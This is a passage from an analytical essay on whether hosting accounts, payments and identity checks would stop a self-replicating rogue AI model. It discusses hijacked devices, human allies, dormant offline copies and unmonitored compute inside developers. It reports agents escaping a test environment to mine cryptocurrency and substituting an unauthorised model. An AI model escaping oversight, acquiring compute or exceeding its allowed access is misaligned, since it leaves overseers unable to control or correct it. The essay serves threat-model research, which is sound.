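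- **Specialised AI tools**, which would spread from machine to machine and either use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or remove it. These don't exist yet and could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. The study excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer notes would probably be better where the authorities can identify specific targets. A rogue model on a few dozen rented servers would be such a case. It would be too small for any of RAND's three options and out of reach of the developer's off switch, so the hosting companies and the police would have to stop it.

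Several groups have begun to plan for the steps in between. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, calls for preparing emergency procedures before an incident. *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), presents a framework for tracking warning signs and reporting them to policymakers.

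*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to respond to an AI that resists control. It proposes measures that escalate with the danger, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. It divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes it. If the authorities lift containment before removing every copy, the remaining copies can operate freely again. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices so that it can return after containment ends.

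These are researchers' proposals, and they don't give a hosting company's night staff a number to call or the authority to act on what they are told.

### Copied weights

Dormant copies are a problem because no issuer can cancel a model's weights the way it could cancel an account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested controlling the hardware instead, by making advanced AI chips run only with a valid licence that somebody could withdraw. According to Axios, the think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against attack, and that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had it. GPUs without the mechanism would still work, including older ones that can run small models.

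Defenders would also struggle to know whether they had deleted every copy. Researchers could estimate how many machines Conficker still infected because those machines kept trying to contact domain names that the researchers controlled. Weights stored on a disk make no such connections. A hosting company can confirm that it has deleted the copy on its own servers, but not that no other copies exist. Even Kimi K3's weights would fit on a single two-terabyte disk, which somebody could unplug and store offline.

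## Whether the dependencies amount to containment

Hosting companies and the police can cut off a rogue model only after somebody has noticed it. If routine upkeep stopped the model anyway, detection would matter much less. Put as strongly as possible, the argument that it would is this:

1. A rogue model needs outside services to run.
2. These services fail without upkeep.
3. Upkeep takes an identity, money and steady competence.
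4. A rogue model lacks at least one of the three.
5. So a rogue model will not persist.

The fourth step is easier to satisfy than it looks, because being anonymous, poor or careless could each be enough to stop a rogue model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has an even chance of avoiding each problem. If those chances are independent, it avoids all three only one time in eight.

Routine operational dependencies amount to containment only if they reliably stop rogue models, which means stopping nearly all of them, not just the typical one. If they stopped 95 rogue models in 100, the other five would keep running, and some of those could start new copies.

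### Four ways of running

Every copy of a model needs a processor, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which somebody has to supply. A rogue model therefore needs outside services, but the argument requires services that the model has to maintain itself. A rented server is one example, since the provider expects to be paid. A rogue model could instead run on hijacked machines, on a computer that a willing person provides or, without permission, on its developer's systems.

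The table shows which dependencies bind in each case, meaning that neglecting them could take the model offline or stop it growing.

| Dependency | Rented servers | Hijacked machines | Willing human host | Developer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server and processors | Bind: the rental has to renew | Owner supplies them unknowingly | Host supplies them | Company supplies them unknowingly |
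| Account and identity checks | Bind | Don't bind | Host passes them | Don't bind: the agent already has access |
| Payment | Binds | Owner pays | Host pays | Company pays |
| Quota | Binds mainly on growth | Doesn't bind | Binds only if the host rents | Binds on growth |
| Keys and tokens | Bind for outside services | Bind for outside services | Bind, but the host can renew them | Bind: the company can cancel them |
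| Certificate and domain name | Bind only if the model serves the public | Bind only if the model serves the public | Bind only if the model serves the public | Don't bind |
| Network connection | Comes with the rental | Owner supplies it | Host supplies it | Company supplies it and can monitor it |
| Likely end | Unpaid bill or closed account | Owner resets, cleans or replaces the machine | Host gives up, runs out of money or is arrested | Staff find it |

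The model has to find a customer's identity and a means of payment itself only when it runs on rented servers. In the other three cases, someone else has already arranged both.

A defender of the argument can reply that the AI still depends on whoever controls the machines it runs on. The owner of a hijacked machine can unplug it, a host can change their mind, and a company can shut down its own servers. These dependencies are real, but each requires a person to notice something or make a decision. Upkeep looked like a safeguard because a lapse could stop the AI without anyone doing either.

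The four arrangements also offer very different hardware. Hijacked household devices are weak, and a private host might own one or two gaming GPUs. The developer has the best hardware and employs staff to monitor it.

### Fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman's study of household devices is the best evidence on how little hardware a model can run on. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) summarises the main results. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in all, connected them and ran a single 26-billion-parameter model across them.

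It ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one, so the boxes produced one every two and a half seconds or so. Suppose an upkeep chore takes 50,000 tokens, counting the model's reasoning, its commands and the output it has to read. At that speed the chore would take:

50,000 / 0.39 ≈ 128,000 seconds ≈ 36 hours

That is about a day and a half. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because models can usually read text faster than they can write it. A model this slow could still answer a hosting company that allowed a week for a reply, but it couldn't add credit in time to a prepaid server that was about to run out. Forty such chores would take about 59 days of the year.

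However, a model running on TV boxes, the cheapest hardware, would do this upkeep slowly but would also need to do little of it.

Running on many weak machines also makes an instance easier to interrupt. If each TV box holds a different part of the model, losing one stops the whole instance until another box takes over that part. If each box had a 99 per cent chance of staying on for a given day, the chance that all 15 would stay on through a day-and-a-half task would be only about 80 per cent. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so an instance would also have to work across several homes' internet connections, which would probably slow it further.

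The researchers separately tested whether a model could spread. In a closed network of eight emulated devices (software imitations of real ones), GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had removed a security step. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The two results also come from different models. GLM-5.2 spread successfully but is too large to run on household devices, and the small models that can run on them still make mistakes over the whole process. A working replicator would need GLM-5.2's ability in a small model. Zhou and Freeman expected that by the end of 2026, which is close.

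An AI replicator would have an advantage over ordinary malware because it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. The author of ordinary malware usually has to prepare for each type of device in advance.

Even smaller hardware seems to be a serious handicap for now. Saxton put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap computer with four gigabytes of memory and gave it control of three household devices. The model followed its rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. Such a model might run on a forgotten machine for a long time, but it would be no use in resolving a problem with a bank.

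### On the developer's own systems

A model that runs without permission inside the company that developed it has no bills to pay, and it can use the company's existing copies of its weights instead of making its own. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

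80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how METR's David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic, imagining himself as a malicious Claude and looking for weaknesses. Rein found that an agent might get enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses as people find them.

Rein expected the company to catch such a deployment within a few days, or weeks at most, because an agent has to take many actions to achieve anything and could make a mistake in any of them. The deployment would also leave traces in the company's billing records. A company that unknowingly pays the bills could therefore still notice them, and a deployment of this kind would probably end well before ninety days. But it would end because of an investigation, and the only routine upkeep that seems to matter much is keeping the agent's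 credentials valid.

Motive, one of the items on METR's list, has a fairly mundane explanation. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent that runs out of computing power may look for more so that it can finish. In at least one reported case, mentioned in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an experimental agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

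A rogue deployment inside a company doesn't automatically lead to a copy outside it. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. In May 2026 Google DeepMind was still planning a similar rule, and Meta had no such protection that outsiders knew of.

METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust as models improved. The agents it assessed are about nine months old. If task horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since then, they are now between five and six times as long. That doubling rate comes from software tasks, which are easier to practise than hiding from an investigation.

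### Who has to do the upkeep

The premise that services fail without upkeep is well supported for rented GPUs. The objection is that an operator can do much of the upkeep in advance. 80,000 Hours reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days on the internet and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. At $2 an hour, the $5,000 would have paid for 104 days of running time on a GPU.

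The money would still run out eventually, so the premise holds. But how long it lasted would depend on how much the model started with, and hardly at all on how careful it was.

The next premise, that upkeep takes an identity, money and steady competence, is also true of most rented servers. But the model doesn't have to supply all three. A human helper can provide the identity and the money, and scripts can do much of the routine upkeep, so the model only has to handle unfamiliar faults.

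Helpers also upset the one-in-eight estimate, which treated identity, money and competence as independent. One helper can bring all three. Suppose that one rogue model in five has such a helper and that the rest have the same even chances as before. The share with everything they need is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

That is 30 per cent, more than twice the earlier figure. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change isn't.

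Helpers are unreliable because they get bored, lose their jobs or have second thoughts. This is probably a good reason to expect most models with helpers to stop running within a few years, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to stop within weeks or months.

In early 2026, the evidence on competence gave quite good support to the premise that a rogue model lacks at least one of the three. Besides the four runs that earned nothing, there was a METR test that asked the best models inside Anthropic to tell 16 effective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. The models scored close to chance. An agent that can't recognise a good plan is unlikely to survive for long when people are looking for it.

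Routine upkeep requires less strategy than that, however, and agents can be resourceful when a service lapses. In another case that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older model through an account that had run out of credit. It searched online, found somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead. This was cheating, since the task specified the older model, but the agent had also recovered from a lapsed dependency without human help or payment.

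Palisade's replication tests show how quickly this kind of competence can improve, so the premise is getting weaker on this point. But a more capable model is still not a legal person, and a bank still won't issue it a card. Identity checks would therefore be a lasting barrier if they were unavoidable, but they can be avoided in three of the four arrangements in the table, and some small hosting companies barely check identity.

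### Whether paying for compute is easy to stop

If a rogue model had to pay for its computing power, somebody might be able to stop it at that point. Researchers argued about this on the AI Alignment Forum under Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024). Segerie reasoned that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour, a model that can keep earning that much can multiply until something limits its copies, and that the copies may then be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

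One commenter thought the threat overrated because rogue models would have to operate at the fringes of society, with far less compute than the leading AI companies and with people constantly trying to shut them down. The commenter accepted that crimes which bring in money are hard to stop, but thought that paying for compute with the proceeds was "relatively easy to stop". On this view, growth puts the model at greater risk because a bigger operation is easier to detect.

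Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, disagreed. Wijk thought that a rogue model with money would still face three constraints: getting GPUs, setting them up and maintaining them if it hadn't rented them from a cloud provider, and avoiding the people trying to shut it down. None seemed to Wijk to require superhuman ability. So many untracked GPUs are already scattered around the world that preventing a model from getting any would take an extraordinary effort.

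Wijk claimed only that shutting down every rogue model of roughly human ability "might be quite tough", even if governments tried hard. Wijk agreed that the world could limit the scale of such operations, and didn't claim that rogue models could get even 5 per cent of all GPUs or compete with well-funded companies.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the amount of compute is specified. One participant guessed that a leading model's weights might occupy five terabytes even after compression, and would need eight to 12 machines with eight H100s each. At $2 per GPU per hour, that costs $93,000 to $140,000 a month. Few customers spend that much, and a government could plausibly make providers check all of them. A single GPU costs $1,460 a month, which is an ordinary purchase for a student or a small company, and checking every customer of that size in every country would take much more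 work.

Policy so far fits this division. The US rule of November 2026 applies to the equivalent of hundreds of H100s, while the 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers of any size never came into force. Nobody has seriously tried to restrict small amounts of compute, so the claim that it would be easy remains untested. Small models keep improving, so the purchases that are hardest to police are becoming more useful, which favours Wijk's side.

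METR reached a similar conclusion in a separate analysis of "rogue replication". According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, it found no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying at large scale, with fraud among the possible sources of income. This doesn't show that replication would succeed, however, because many lesser obstacles could together prevent it.

Competition may be one of them. Another commenter under Segerie's post pointed out that companies will run agents like these legally and keep adding more while they are profitable. This lowers the price of AI work, or raises the price of compute, until an agent earns only about what it costs to run. A rogue model would presumably have higher costs than a legitimate business, since it can't sign a long contract or choose freely among providers. If its competitors just broke even renting GPUs at $2 an hour, a rogue model earning the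 same revenue but paying $2.50 would lose $365 a month on each GPU.

Such a loss would gradually cut off a model that paid for its computing power with legitimate work, but it wouldn't affect one running on stolen or donated computing power.

Wijk also suggested that if tests showed a model couldn't run an operation like this without being shut down, it probably couldn't pose a threat. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied that a model might still do serious harm using the access its own developer had given it. Wijk agreed and narrowed the claim to models operating independently.

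### A weak model on its own

A 27-billion-parameter model running on one rented GPU, with $1,000 of prepaid credit and nobody to help it, would run out of credit in about three weeks. It would then need more money to keep running, and the record of much stronger models suggests that it wouldn't get any.

The argument holds in this case, because the model will almost certainly stop running even if nobody is looking for it. But when it stops depends on how much money it starts with. With $5,000, it could still be running after ninety days even if it did nothing, though it might lose the server earlier by mishandling a message from the provider.

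The same model running on hijacked household devices would not have to pay for computing power. For now, its own mistakes, rather than a failure of upkeep, would probably stop it from spreading.

### A strong model with one human ally

Suppose the model is as capable as the best available and one person wants to keep it running. That person opens the account in their own name, supplies a payment card and answers the phone. The model writes the scripts and fixes whatever breaks.

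Cost is almost the only part of the argument that remains. Eight GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $11,680 a month, which is more than most people could pay for long, so either the ally has to be rich or the model has to earn money. The electricity to run a smaller model on the ally's own computer costs less than many people spend on a hobby. A machine that draws 500 watts uses 365 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $73 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

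It is debatable whether such a model is rogue. If the ally would switch it off when it misbehaved, it has an operator of sorts, even if its developer never authorised one. If the ally wouldn't, or has stopped monitoring it, nobody is really in control. The electricity bill gets paid in both situations, so we can't tell them apart by checking whether the model's routine dependencies are met.

The ally is still a single point of failure. If they die or go to prison, the model loses access to the account and the card and has to pay the next bill without their help, though it would have had time to prepare.

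### Many copies on one account

Ten copies on one provider account are usually not much more secure than one, because they all depend on that account. Suppose the account has an even chance of lasting a year, and each copy has a 90 per cent chance of lasting if the account does. A single copy then has a 45 per cent chance of still running after a year. Adding nine more copies raises the chance that at least one is running to just under 50 per cent.

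They have also multiplied the bill by ten, and larger bills attract attention, so the even chance for the account may be too generous.

The argument holds up well only while the copies share an account, because a single lapse then removes all of them. A second account would need its own identity and means of payment, so identity checks matter more to a lineage trying to spread its risks than to a single copy trying to stay where it is.

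### Time and scale

Even where upkeep doesn't contain a rogue model, it may slow the model enough for somebody to find it. Take the earlier example of copies on rented GPUs, with a net growth rate of 0.2 a month. Growing from one copy to 100 would take:

ln 100 / 0.2 ≈ 23 months

By then the lineage would be spending $146,000 a month. If copies on household devices doubled every five days, they would reach 100 in about 33 days at no cost. The need for accounts and payments could therefore give defenders nearly two years against the lineage that pays for its computing, but no extra time against copies on household devices, which have no accounts to lose.

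Upkeep also brings a model into contact with people who might notice something odd. If each exchange with a provider or bank had a 2 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 22 per cent over 12 exchanges and 55 per cent over 40. Stricter checks could help even if a model could pass them, because each one gives somebody another chance to ask questions. Automatic payments make detection less likely because they give nobody a reason to look.

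The limit on scale is easier to defend than the limit on persistence, and Wijk and the sceptical commenter both accepted some version of it. Scale is limited because rented copies cost money and the others run slowly. A thousand groups of TV boxes like the one Zhou and Freeman built would contain 15,000 devices and produce 390 tokens a second in total. One modern datacentre server can produce more than that with a model of the same size. A lineage running on such devices might be very hard to eradicate but still get little work done.

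These dependencies help only if somebody uses the time they provide. An alarm at a bank has to reach a person who understands what it might mean, and at present the bank would most likely block the card and investigate no further.

Friction also changes which copies are left. Suppose a lineage starts with 90 copies on rented servers, which stop at a rate of 0.3 a month, and ten with willing hosts, which stop at 0.05 a month. If no copy starts another, about two or three of the rented ones and five or six of the hosted ones will remain after a year. The hosted share of the lineage will have risen from a tenth to more than two thirds. The unpaid bills and closed accounts that removed most of the first hundred would have much less effect on the remaining eight or so.
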